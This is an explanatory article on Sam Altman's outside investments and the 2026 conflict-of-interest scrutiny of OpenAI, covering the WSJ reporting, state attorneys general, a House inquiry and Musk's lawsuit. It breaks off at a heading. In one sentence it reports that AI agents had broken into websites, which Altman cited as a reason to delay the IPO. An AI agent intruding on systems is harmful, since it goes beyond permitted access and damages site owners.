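# Sam Altman's private investments and the conflict-of-interest dispute at OpenAI

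## Altman's holdings, his pay and the April 2026 report

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, and one of Silicon Valley's most active private investors. He holds no OpenAI shares in his own name. Forbes estimated his fortune at about $4 billion in May 2026. It comes from stakes in other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports that lawyers in a California court that month showed a list of his stakes in such companies, valued at more than $2 billion in total. Some of the directors who briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023 had worried about these interests. In 2026 a congressional committee, ten state attorneys general and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who was suing the company, raised the issue again.

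A person has a conflict of interest when they could gain privately from a decision they make for an organisation, whether or not they act on that interest. A hospital's purchasing manager whose wife owns one of the firms bidding for a contract has a conflict as soon as the bids arrive, even if he does nothing to help her firm and it loses. Self-dealing means using a position in an organisation to benefit oneself at the organisation's expense. Comparing a person's holdings with the organisation's deals is enough to establish a conflict, but establishing self-dealing takes evidence that the person steered the decision and that the organisation was worse off as a result, which is much harder for outsiders to get. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about "potential conflicts of interest", while Musk and the attorneys general, according to Reuters, accuse him of self-dealing.

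In accounting, a related-party transaction is a deal between a company and one of its insiders or large owners, or a business in which they have a material interest. Such deals are lawful, and some benefit both sides. An insider can manage the conflict by stepping aside from the decision (recusal), or end it by selling the holding or giving up control of it (divestment). People define the scope of recusal differently. Under cross-examination in May 2026 about Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company he partly owns, Altman said that his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported from the trial. Under that definition, an executive could still suggest a deal and argue for it.

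### OpenAI's structure and Altman's pay

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, and reorganised again on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace any of them at any time. Nearly the same people sit on both boards. The Foundation's board consists of Altman and seven independent directors, including Bret Taylor, who chairs it. Another of the seven, Zico Kolter, heads the safety committee and attends the Group's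 board only as a non-voting observer.

When the reorganisation closed, the Foundation held 26% of the Group, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The percentages have probably shifted, because OpenAI has raised a great deal of money since then, but they still give a rough idea of who would bear the loss from a bad deal. If OpenAI overpaid a supplier by $100 million, about $26 million of the loss would fall on the Foundation, which is a charity.

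Altman has only a small financial stake in OpenAI. His salary was $66,000 in 2024, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), and he has no direct equity, meaning shares in his own name or in a vehicle of his own. He does have a small indirect stake through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. OpenAI also paid some of its staff in profit-participation units, which worked much like shares, but a company spokesperson told Bloomberg in 2024 that Altman had none. He reportedly took no equity in the new company when OpenAI reorganised in 2025, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

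In an apparent exception, the regulatory filings listed Altman as the owner of more than 75% of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which had raised $175 million to buy stakes in young AI companies. The same spokesperson said that Altman had put none of his own money into the fund and would take none of its gains. The filings record legal ownership, which may be a poor guide to financial interest.

Altman has given several reasons for holding no shares in OpenAI. At a Senate hearing in 2023, he said he did the job because he loved it. He has also said that he does not need the money, as The Information reported, and that he does not want wealth to corrupt the safe development of AI. He again explained his lack of equity in October 2026, to Vanity Fair, according to *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026).

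Without OpenAI shares, Altman has no personal stake in the company's share price, but he has more to gain if OpenAI makes deals that favor outside companies he has invested in. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of the company he runs and 30% of one of its suppliers. If his company overpays the supplier by $100 million, he gains about $30 million on his supplier shares and loses about $10 million on his shares in the company he runs. If he owned no shares in the company he runs, he would gain the same $30 million and lose nothing. Having such an incentive doesn't mean a person acts on it, but it is why Altman's outside holdings attract more attention than those of a founder whose wealth is mostly in his own company.

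### How he built the portfolio

Altman came to investing through Y Combinator, which gives young companies a little money and coaching in return for a small share. He and the founders of Reddit, the discussion site, were in its first class in 2005. His company was Loopt, a location-sharing service that later sold for little more than it had raised. He became Y Combinator's president in 2014 and left in 2019 to run OpenAI. The job gave him an early look at a large share of Silicon Valley's new companies, and he put his own money into many of them. By his own estimate, he and his funds have invested in more than 400 companies, including Airbnb and the payments company Stripe.

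Most of this money moved through two sets of funds. Hydrazine Capital, a venture firm Altman founded, invested his own money alongside that of outsiders such as Peter Thiel. It has since become his family office, a private firm that manages one family's investments. Apollo Projects invests in what it calls "moonshots", or very ambitious long shots. Massa and Galpotthawela (2024), in *OpenAI’s $86 billion valuation isn’t even part of Sam Altman’s fortune*, estimated from regulatory filings that he had $1.2 billion in the Hydrazine funds and $434 million in Apollo. Their estimate of his total fortune, at least $2 billion, excluded holdings whose size they could not determine, such as one in Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company.

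Altman made his two largest known investments with his own cash. In 2021 he put $375 million into Helion, three quarters of a $500 million funding round. He also put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which hopes to add ten healthy years to human life. He told MIT Technology Review that the two investments took basically all of his liquid net worth.

Altman still went on investing, partly with borrowed money. Jin, Dotan and Hagey (2024), in *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich*, reported that he had a line of credit from JPMorgan Chase, for many years his personal bank, and had used it to put hundreds of millions of dollars more into private companies. His existing startup shares served as collateral, so he could buy more without selling any. If the collateral loses value, a lender will normally want more of it or its money back, and shares in a private company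 are hard to sell quickly. Jin and colleagues called the strategy rare among venture capitalists, because so many startups fail. The borrowing also bears on the conflict of interest, because an investor who has borrowed against his holdings has more reason than most to care what they are worth in a given year.

The same article put the holdings that Altman controlled at $2.8 billion or more in early 2024. This was not quite his net worth, because part of the money in his funds belonged to other people and the bank had a claim on some of the rest. Over the next two years, estimates of his wealth rose, and a lawsuit resolved some of the uncertainty about it.

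### The list shown in court

Musk's suit accused Altman and others of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. On 12 May 2026 his lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, presented the court with a document listing nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI, with the fair market value of each stake on 31 December 2025. The table is based on Reuters' report of the document; a dash marks the four stakes for which Reuters gave no figure.

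| Company | Business | Altman's stake at 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Nuclear fusion | $1.7 billion |
| Stripe | Payments and financial software | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million |
| Degree (better known as Lattice) | People-management software | – |
| Humane | AI devices | – |
| Software Applications | AI software | – |
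| Trialspark (now Formation Bio) | AI for drug development | – |
| Reddit | Discussion site | Already sold |

Altman's three largest stakes total about $2.6 billion. Helion makes up roughly two thirds of that, so by dollar value the dispute over his conflicts of interest is mostly about Helion.

The size of Altman's stake in a company matters, but so does how much a deal with OpenAI could change that company's value. His $633 million stake in Stripe is about 1% of the company even at the $65 billion valuation Quartz reported in 2024. Stripe also has many other customers, so it is hard to see how any contract with OpenAI could make him noticeably richer. By contrast, Altman testified that he owns roughly a third of Helion, which has no revenue. Its valuation therefore depends on investors' expectations, which a promise from a famous customer can change.

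The date of the list also matters, because private companies have no daily share price and their estimated value jumps when they raise money. Helion was valued at $5.4 billion at the end of 2025. In June 2026 it raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, according to Tech Times' *Helion Raises $465 Million at $15.5 Billion* (2026). If Altman kept roughly the same share of the company, his stake rose from $1.7 billion to well over $4 billion in half a year. He has not sold that stake, and Helion has yet to sell any electricity, so the gain could disappear.

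A list of Altman's holdings depends heavily on its date, as his Reddit stake shows. Jin and colleagues put the stake held by Altman and the entities he controls at $754 million in mid-2024, shortly after OpenAI announced a partnership with the site. That would have made it one of the largest items in the table, but he had sold it by the end of 2025, so the total of more than $2 billion excludes it.

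The document also covers only companies that had done business with OpenAI. It omits Altman's hundreds of other investments, including any in companies that had only been in talks with OpenAI.

### The Wall Street Journal's article of April 2026

On 16 April 2026, less than a month before Molo produced his list, The Wall Street Journal published *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line Between OpenAI's Interests and His Own*, by its reporters Berber Jin and Kate Clark. Jin had also worked on the 2024 investigation of the same subject, when OpenAI was worth about a tenth as much.

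Jin and Clark's central claim is that OpenAI never resolved the problem its directors faced in 2023, when they knew too little about what Altman owned to judge how he might gain from the deals he pursued for the company. The board that took over after his return set up an audit committee to oversee the accounts and review conflicts of interest among directors and officers. The board also adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy but never published the details.

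The article revealed that Altman had wanted OpenAI to invest roughly $500 million in Helion, which OpenAI declined to do, and that he had explored a takeover of Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which Hydrazine has a previously unreported stake. Jin and Clark also mentioned Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that Altman co-founded and that OpenAI said in January 2026 it was backing. Merge Labs is a weaker example of a conflict of interest than the other two because Altman sits on its board but has no equity in it, according to Business Today's summary of the article.

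The reporters contrasted these cases with public companies, where boards usually stop top executives from taking large stakes in outside ventures and pay them largely in shares, so that they do well when the company does. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg hold most of their wealth in companies they run, and much of it is visible in public filings, whereas Altman's is spread over hundreds of private companies that disclose very little. The article also reported that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's top product executive, had told staff in March to treat the success of its rival Anthropic as a warning and to focus on products for professionals and businesses. A fusion company and a rocket maker did not fit that focus well. Jin and Clark wrote that some shareholders had privately begun to doubt whether Altman should lead OpenAI through a stock market listing.

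The article includes little of OpenAI's response. Taylor, who chairs the board, said in a statement that he saw every day why Altman was "so uniquely qualified to be leading this company", which addressed the doubts about Altman's leadership but not the conflicts of interest. He had been more specific in 2024, when he told the Journal that Altman had "consistently followed policies and been transparent about his investments" and that a fully independent audit committee reviewed every potential conflict involving directors and officers. The article also reported that Altman had recused himself from formal decisions about Helion, and people close to OpenAI said that the talks with Stoke were no longer active.

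Most of the new information in the article came from people whom Jin and Clark did not name, but other evidence supports some of it. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman left the company's board in March so that Helion and OpenAI could explore future partnerships, and that he had recused himself from a potential deal between them. The article had said that Helion, without OpenAI's money, was now looking for $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion. The round that closed in June was larger, but the valuation was almost exactly that, which suggests that the reporters' sources knew Helion's finances well. The article remains the only source for the claims that the Helion proposal made some OpenAI employees uneasy and that some of them stayed out of an internal chat channel about it for fear that their messages would end up in court.

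In a letter of 8 May, James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, repeated the $500 million figure and the story of the chat channel. His footnotes for both lead back to Jin and Clark, so the letter is not an independent source for either. Comer also used his authority to ask for documents, requesting all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, and asked Altman for a briefing on the audit committee.

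### The postponed stock market listing

The article drew attention partly because OpenAI was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. In April, OpenAI planned to hold the IPO in 2026 at a valuation of around $850 billion, and Fortune (2026) put the company's value at $852 billion the following month. Before an IPO, an American company has to file a registration document, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. It may first submit a confidential draft to the SEC's staff, which investors cannot read.

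OpenAI took that first step in the spring or early summer. It announced the filing on 8 June in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), describing the submission only as recent and writing, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." OpenAI had not decided when to list and said "it may be a while", since some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. On a podcast the previous December, Altman had put his excitement about running a public company at "zero percent".

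The expected IPO date then slipped. Two days after the announcement, PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026) reported that Altman had told employees to expect an IPO within a year. Later in June, The New York Times reported that the company was leaning towards 2027, partly because shares in Musk's SpaceX had jumped and then tumbled after its listing. On 19 August, the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027 if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026).

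When pressed about OpenAI going public in an interview published on 12 September, Altman replied, "I would say not 2026" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He gave safety as the reason and did not mention his investments. After a run of incidents in which AI agents had broken into websites, he thought it "an ill-advised moment to go public", and he wanted OpenAI to be free to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

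OpenAI has found it harder to raise money since then. At the end of October, the Financial Times reported that the company was seeking about $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). In September it had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. On 4 November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a technology conference in California that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By 1 December, the IPO was expected in the first half of 2027, and OpenAI had still not completed the smaller private round (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

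## What Altman's critics and defenders argue

The ten state attorneys general, the House committee and Elon Musk's lawyers all point to Helion, but they disagree about who is harmed. The attorneys general and the committee both cite the Journal's reporting. The attorneys general were concerned about teachers and police officers whose pension funds would own OpenAI shares, while James Comer, the committee's chairman, asked about money given to charity. Musk's lawyers argued that the leaders of OpenAI's nonprofit, which Musk had helped fund, had plundered it.

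Altman says he disclosed his interests and stepped aside where he should have. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, supported the claim about disclosure in sworn testimony.

### The attorneys general and the state pensions

Montana Attorney General Austin Knudsen led the letter to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins on 12 May 2026. The attorneys general of Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia joined him. All ten are Republicans. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* gives the full list, though some early reports counted only six states.

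In their letter, the attorneys general accuse Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest". They write that because he holds no direct equity in OpenAI, his interests have "only limited alignment" with the company's financial performance. *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*, Infinity Compliance's repost of a Wall Street Journal article from May, quotes the letter.

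The attorneys general were also concerned about their own states' pension funds. Many pension funds hold index funds, which copy a published list of companies and have to buy shares in any company added to it, whatever their managers think of its chief executive. At a valuation of around $850 billion, OpenAI would probably join the main indexes soon after listing. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reports that the attorneys general wrote that state pensions would then be "forced buyers" of its shares. Knudsen made the same argument in Montana, where Montana Public Radio's *Briefs* (2026) reported his concern for the retirement money of the state's teachers and police officers.

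The direct loss to any one pension fund would probably be small. If OpenAI had put $500 million into Helion, as Altman proposed, and lost all of it, the loss would be about 0.06% of an $850 billion company. A fund with $100 million of OpenAI shares would bear roughly $59,000 of that. A bad long-term contract for power or chips could cost far more, and so could a scandal that forced Altman out. Still, the attorneys general have a stronger case for requesting information than for warning of "enormous financial risk" to pensions.

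They also want full disclosure so that investors can make informed decisions, which is in some tension with their claim that their own pension funds will have no choice about buying the shares. Disclosure could still help a forced buyer indirectly. If investors who are free to stay away disliked what they read, they would pay less for the shares, and the index funds would then buy at the lower price. Executives may also behave better when they know outsiders will read about their deals.

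The attorneys general asked for four things to appear in OpenAI's filings, according to a Legal Newsline report in Columbia Gorge News:

- Altman's direct and indirect investments in any company that does business with OpenAI, or may do so in future
- every transaction in which he sought OpenAI's money or custom for a company he had a stake in, and how the board reviewed, approved or rejected it
- the circumstances of his removal in November 2023, the board's findings about his candor and his outside investments, and the steps taken since
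- the arrangements for managing and disclosing his conflicts of interest after the IPO

The request about transactions is the most ambitious because it includes proposals the board rejected. A rejected deal does not appear in a company's accounts, but it may be the best evidence of how an executive used his position and whether the directors opposed him.

The attorneys general also wrote that the SEC "must not permit that apparent misconduct to persist" once OpenAI is public. That request goes beyond a normal IPO review, in which the SEC's staff check whether a company has told investors what the law requires but don't judge whether its chief executive is fit for the job. Enforcement cases are separate, and the SEC under Atkins has brought fewer of them against Wall Street, according to the article that Infinity Compliance reposted.

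The SEC declined to comment on the letter in May. Because OpenAI's draft filing is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether SEC staff have since asked the company any of the attorneys general's questions. A separate investigation by state attorneys general, unrelated to Altman's investments, became public on 13 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that it concerns health data, marketing to children and the elderly, and safety testing.

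A July commentary in Fortune (2026) also called on the SEC to make OpenAI's conflicts of interest clear to investors, but it focused mainly on the risks of the company's structure. A charity controls OpenAI's board, and a court could enforce the charitable mission at the shareholders' expense. Ordinary investors would face that risk even if Altman sold everything he owns.

### The House inquiry into charitable money

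Comer, a Kentucky Republican, wrote to Altman on 8 May. His committee was investigating nonprofits that invest in startups, and whether such investments artificially inflate the startups' valuations. He wrote that the results would inform possible legislation on conflicts of interest and on the auditing of nonprofits and startups.

A small investment can greatly raise a private company's valuation, because the price the latest investor pays sets the estimated value of everyone else's shares. Suppose an insider owns 30% of a startup last valued at $200 million, a stake worth $60 million. A charity he runs then buys $20 million of new shares at a price that values the startup at $1 billion. His stake is now worth nearly $300 million on paper, though only $20 million has changed hands. He may also be able to borrow more against his shares, as Altman has borrowed against his. The charity has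 paid a fair price if the startup really is worth $1 billion, but if it is worth less, the charity has overpaid and enriched the insider.

As his example, Comer cited the Journal's report that the proposed deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. The example fits his theory only in part, because OpenAI declined to invest, and most of the money would have come from its investors and customers rather than from donors. Still, if OpenAI had invested and lost the whole $500 million, about $130 million of the loss would have fallen on the charity, based on its 26% stake at the reorganisation.

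Comer set a deadline of 22 May for the conflict-of-interest policies and the briefing on the audit committee. He wanted the briefing from OpenAI's chief legal officer, its general counsel or another officer who oversees that committee, and he also requested all documents and communications about it since 2015. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reported that he had demanded Altman's testimony by the same date, but the letter from the House Oversight Committee contains no such demand. The letter is a request rather than a subpoena. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave the briefing or handed over the documents, or whether the House committee has taken the inquiry further.

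### Musk's lawsuit and the verdict

Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, for unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, alleging that they had diverted money given for a charitable purpose. He also sued Microsoft, accusing it of helping them. He wanted the defendants to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and the for-profit business to be dismantled.

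Musk's suit was mainly about how a charity came to own a piece of an $852 billion business, but his lawyers also used Altman's investments to argue that Altman had gained personally. Unlike Brockman, who owned OpenAI shares worth nearly $30 billion, Altman owned none, so the lawyers pointed to his other companies. They argued that he had run both the nonprofit and the business while he owned stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as Helion and Cerebras, which later made large deals with OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

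Questioning Altman on 12 May, Musk's lawyer, Molo, said that Altman had an "obvious conflict" when he led OpenAI's negotiations with Reddit. Molo also got him to acknowledge that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went into securing energy and computing power. Altman did that work while chairing the board of Helion, which hopes to sell energy. This admission was probably more useful to the critics than any single deal, because it meant that the conflict affected much of Altman's daily work and that stepping aside from occasional votes could not remove it.

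Much of the cross-examination was about honesty. Molo listed four former colleagues and directors who had testified that Altman lied or misled people, and Altman disagreed with them. Molo also brought up Altman's 2023 statement to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. He had not mentioned his indirect interest through Y Combinator, which he confirmed in court, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The interest is small, but the omission matters to critics because disclosure depends on what an executive chooses to mention. Altman's lawyers complained in a brief that Molo had produced "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew reported.

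On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue, and they concluded that he had known of the alleged wrongs for longer than that. Musk said that he had understood what was happening only in late 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She agreed and immediately dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

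The jurors did not rule on conflicts of interest. They answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026). They did not decide whether anyone had breached a charitable trust or enriched himself unjustly, or whether Musk had behaved badly by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival business, as OpenAI alleged. The ruling on timing also has little bearing on the disputed deals. OpenAI signed its agreements with Reddit and Helion in 2024, the year Musk sued, so he cannot have known about them more than three years before suing.

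Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would find it hard to win because the date on which he knew enough to sue is a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact. If he won, the courts would return to his claims about the charity, but they might still never have to decide whether OpenAI paid a fair price in any deal with one of Altman's companies.

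### The case for Altman

Taylor gave the most direct evidence in Altman's favor. He took the stand on 11 May, the day before Altman, and called him "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies. As the board's chairman, Taylor is in a good position to know what Altman told the directors, but he can vouch only for the period since he joined, after the crisis of November 2023. Altman testified that one of his conditions for returning was a new board that "would work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Taylor's account may still be true, but this condition gives critics a reason to want documents as well.

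Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself as appropriate. He described the Reddit negotiations as "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal", in which other people were in the room with him and the board would approve any final terms. He said the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about the matter. He also said he had not signed the 2024 agreement with Helion and was "recused from it on both sides".

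Altman's defenders have a sensible argument. He and his funds have invested in more than 400 companies, many of them in industries that OpenAI buys from. If OpenAI avoided all of them, it would have to do without Stripe, which it might well have chosen under any chief executive. Boards therefore often let an executive keep a financial interest in a company and have other people approve deals with it. On this view, the nine companies in Molo's document are an ordinary result of hiring a busy investor, and the important question is whether the board handled each case properly.

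The order of events also helps Altman. He first invested in Helion in 2015, the year OpenAI began, and made his largest investment there in 2021, three years before the two companies signed anything. He therefore did not buy the shares because he knew a contract was coming. But his critics mostly accuse him of steering OpenAI towards companies he already owned shares in, and buying early makes no difference to that charge.

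Some of the stakes are also very small. Molo asked Altman about a $10 billion computing deal with Cerebras, a company in which Altman held a $3.2 million stake. If the deal had doubled the value of Cerebras, Altman would have gained less than a thousandth of his fortune. He seems unlikely to distort a $10 billion purchase for that amount. He had a much stronger financial incentive with Helion, because doubling its value would have made him $1.7 billion richer on paper.

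Altman's supporters can also argue that a man bent on enriching himself would not have passed up shares in OpenAI, which would probably have made him far richer than Helion has. He told the jury that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started, and then gave early employees equity interests of his own worth "a multiple of that". His lawyers pointed to the charity's stake in the business, by then worth roughly $200 billion, as evidence that nobody had looted it. Altman said he did not believe he could have raised that much through philanthropy. The value of that stake is a good answer to Musk's claim that the defendants "stole a charity", but a weaker answer to the complaint about outside investments, since a company can grow enormously and still overpay one of its suppliers.

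There is no publicly known finding that Altman broke a law or a company rule through these investments, nor a public ruling that clears him. After so much scrutiny, the lack of a finding against him counts for something, but questions remain open. The court in Oakland did not go beyond the question of timing. The SEC's review of the IPO papers is confidential, and the committee's progress is unclear. The SEC had earlier looked into whether Altman misled OpenAI's investors, apparently in early 2024, according to PYMNTS's *SEC Investigates Whether Sam Altman’s Politicking Misled OpenAI Investors*, but the outcome of that inquiry is also unclear.

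### Rivals and partisans

OpenAI's supporters also question the critics' motives. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, about a year and a half before he sued, and his rocket company, SpaceX, has since bought it. In 2025 he made an unsolicited offer of $97 billion for control of OpenAI. That May, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that many of its detractors, including Musk, "stand to massively profit if OpenAI falters". After the verdict, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers was also skeptical of Musk's concern for the public, pointing out that despite his warnings about AI, he was "creating a company that is in the exact same space", according to *Musk v. Altman live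 updates* (Wang, 2026).

Musk also had a financial reason to want bad publicity for OpenAI in the spring of 2026. *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed for its IPO on 1 June and that SpaceX was due to list on 12 June. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX would be asking many of the same investors for money.

Comer and the attorneys general do not compete with OpenAI, but they are all Republicans. Comer supported Musk's work at the Department of Government Efficiency in 2025, which included going after nonprofits accused of fraud. But party loyalty doesn't explain much of the scrutiny, because Altman is also an ally of President Trump and, like Musk, has generally supported Republican efforts to keep AI rules friendly to the industry. OpenAI was also not the only company to face scrutiny. About a week before Knudsen's letter, SOC Investment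 Group asked the SEC to look closely at the filings of Musk's company SpaceX because it doubted that SpaceX's accounts were reliable.

Critics reply that their motives do not change the evidence, which does not depend on trusting Musk. Molo's document gives a value for the Helion stake, and Altman himself testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and had vouched for it as a good deal.

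Motives matter more for interpretation. A rival's lawyer chooses which documents to show and which questions to ask, and has an incentive to say "self-dealing" where a neutral auditor might say "conflict of interest". The attorneys general also used "self-dealing", but none of the passages that the Journal or Legal Newsline quoted from their letter identifies a deal on which OpenAI lost money.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, is harder to dismiss as a rival who wants the company to fail. He has since founded his own AI company, but he told the court that his OpenAI stake was worth about $7 billion. He testified that he had spent months collecting evidence of what he saw as a pattern of deception by Altman. His complaints were about honesty and management, so they support the case about investments only indirectly.

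### Where the two sides disagree

The dispute over disclosure is partly about who needed to know. Taylor's testimony concerns what Altman told the board. The attorneys general want the same information in public filings, where pension funds and other investors can read it. Both sides could be right, because a board can be fully informed about an executive's holdings while outsiders know almost nothing about them. For example, the Journal revealed Altman's stake in Stoke Space only in April 2026, but the directors may have known of it long before. OpenAI has not published dated copies of his declarations to the board, which would show what he told the directors and when.

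The two sides of the recusal dispute agree about much of what Altman did. Critics have not shown that he took part in the final decision on Helion, but they object that he had already suggested and recommended the company. By the time directors vote on a deal, they may have spent months hearing about it from the chief executive, who knows more about the company's needs than they do. Defenders can reply that a chief executive is supposed to bring ideas to the board, and that independent directors can say no, as OpenAI did to the $500 million investment.

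When Altman steps aside from a decision, the person who takes over may also not be independent of him. Brockman disclosed in court that he holds stakes in two startups Altman has backed and a share of Altman's family fund, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). Musk's lawyers said these holdings may have compromised his independence. The ties are a fair reason to keep him out of those decisions, but his stake of almost $30 billion in OpenAI also gives him a strong reason not to let it waste money for Altman's benefit.

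The hardest disagreement for outsiders to settle is over whom the deals served. A company that needs as much electricity and computing power as OpenAI has good reason to talk to Helion and Cerebras, whoever owns them. Microsoft has separately agreed to buy power from Helion's first plant, starting in 2028, which suggests that a large buyer that doesn't employ Altman can see value in Helion. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. A deal can also meet a real need and still be overpriced. Settling the question would require the terms of each contract, the offers OpenAI had from other suppliers, and the board's reasons for its choices.

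The critics propose different remedies because they want to protect different people. Pension funds would gain most from the disclosures that Knudsen and his colleagues requested, while Comer has raised the possibility of new laws on auditing and conflicts of interest at nonprofits. Musk asked the court to remove Altman. Altman and the board have defended the existing system, which relies on disclosure, audit committee review and recusal.

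## What the boards of 2023 and 2024 knew, and what they changed

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. He was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker noted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that the causes of the dismissal are still in dispute three years later. Altman testified that the directors had refused to tell him more than they told the public, according to Lopatto and Field's trial coverage for The Verge (2026).

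The Journal reported that Altman had told some directors too little about the startups he owned for them to judge his interest in OpenAI's deals. When a contract with a small supplier reaches the board, a director needs to know whether Altman or one of his funds holds shares in it. Without a list of his holdings, the directors have to trust Altman to tell them.

### The former directors' accounts

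Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who voted to fire Altman, explained her reasons on The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024. She said that for years Altman had made the board's job difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board", Fortune (2024) reported. She said the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Only the complaint about the fund concerns his finances, and, like the one about ChatGPT, it is that the board didn't know something it should have known.

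In 2026 the jury in Musk's lawsuit watched Toner's recorded deposition. She said Altman's firing began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She attributed it to a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candor rather than any one act. She said the ChatGPT launch had not surprised her because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She also said she had come to believe that Altman did not want to help the directors oversee him.

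Natasha McCauley, a tech entrepreneur who also voted to fire him, testified that the board had "buckets of concerns". The Mendocino Voice (2026) lists them as resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had brought to the board. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

In the testimony that reporters described, neither woman named Altman's investments as a reason for firing him. The jury saw only segments of McCauley's deposition, so she may have discussed the investments elsewhere. But Musk's lawyers were presenting their case that week and wanted to show that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves, so they had a strong reason to play any passage in which a former director complained about Altman's holdings.

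Shivon Zilis, who left the board in 2023 before the firing, did raise concerns about Altman's investments. She testified that a possible deal with Helion had worried her. Altman and Brockman had both invested in the company, it had no product yet, and she said the idea "felt super out of left field". Zilis is the mother of some of Musk's children. A lawyer for OpenAI mocked her for remembering messages that she had not recalled in her deposition. Her account still fits Altman's testimony that he had asked the board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion.

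The old board therefore knew something about Altman's investments. His large investment in Helion was public before he brought up the company with the directors. But they seem not to have had a full list of his holdings and, if Toner is right, he had not told them that he owned the Startup Fund.

James Comer's letter for the House Oversight Committee overstates the role of the investments in Altman's firing. Comer wrote that the board had asked Altman to step down "due to" how little it knew about them. He cited the Journal, but Jin and Clark had claimed only that Altman's potential conflicts contributed to the firing. The former directors' testimony is consistent with their weaker claim. The directors distrusted Altman for several reasons, and his reticence about what he owned was probably one of the smaller ones.

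### The OpenAI Startup Fund

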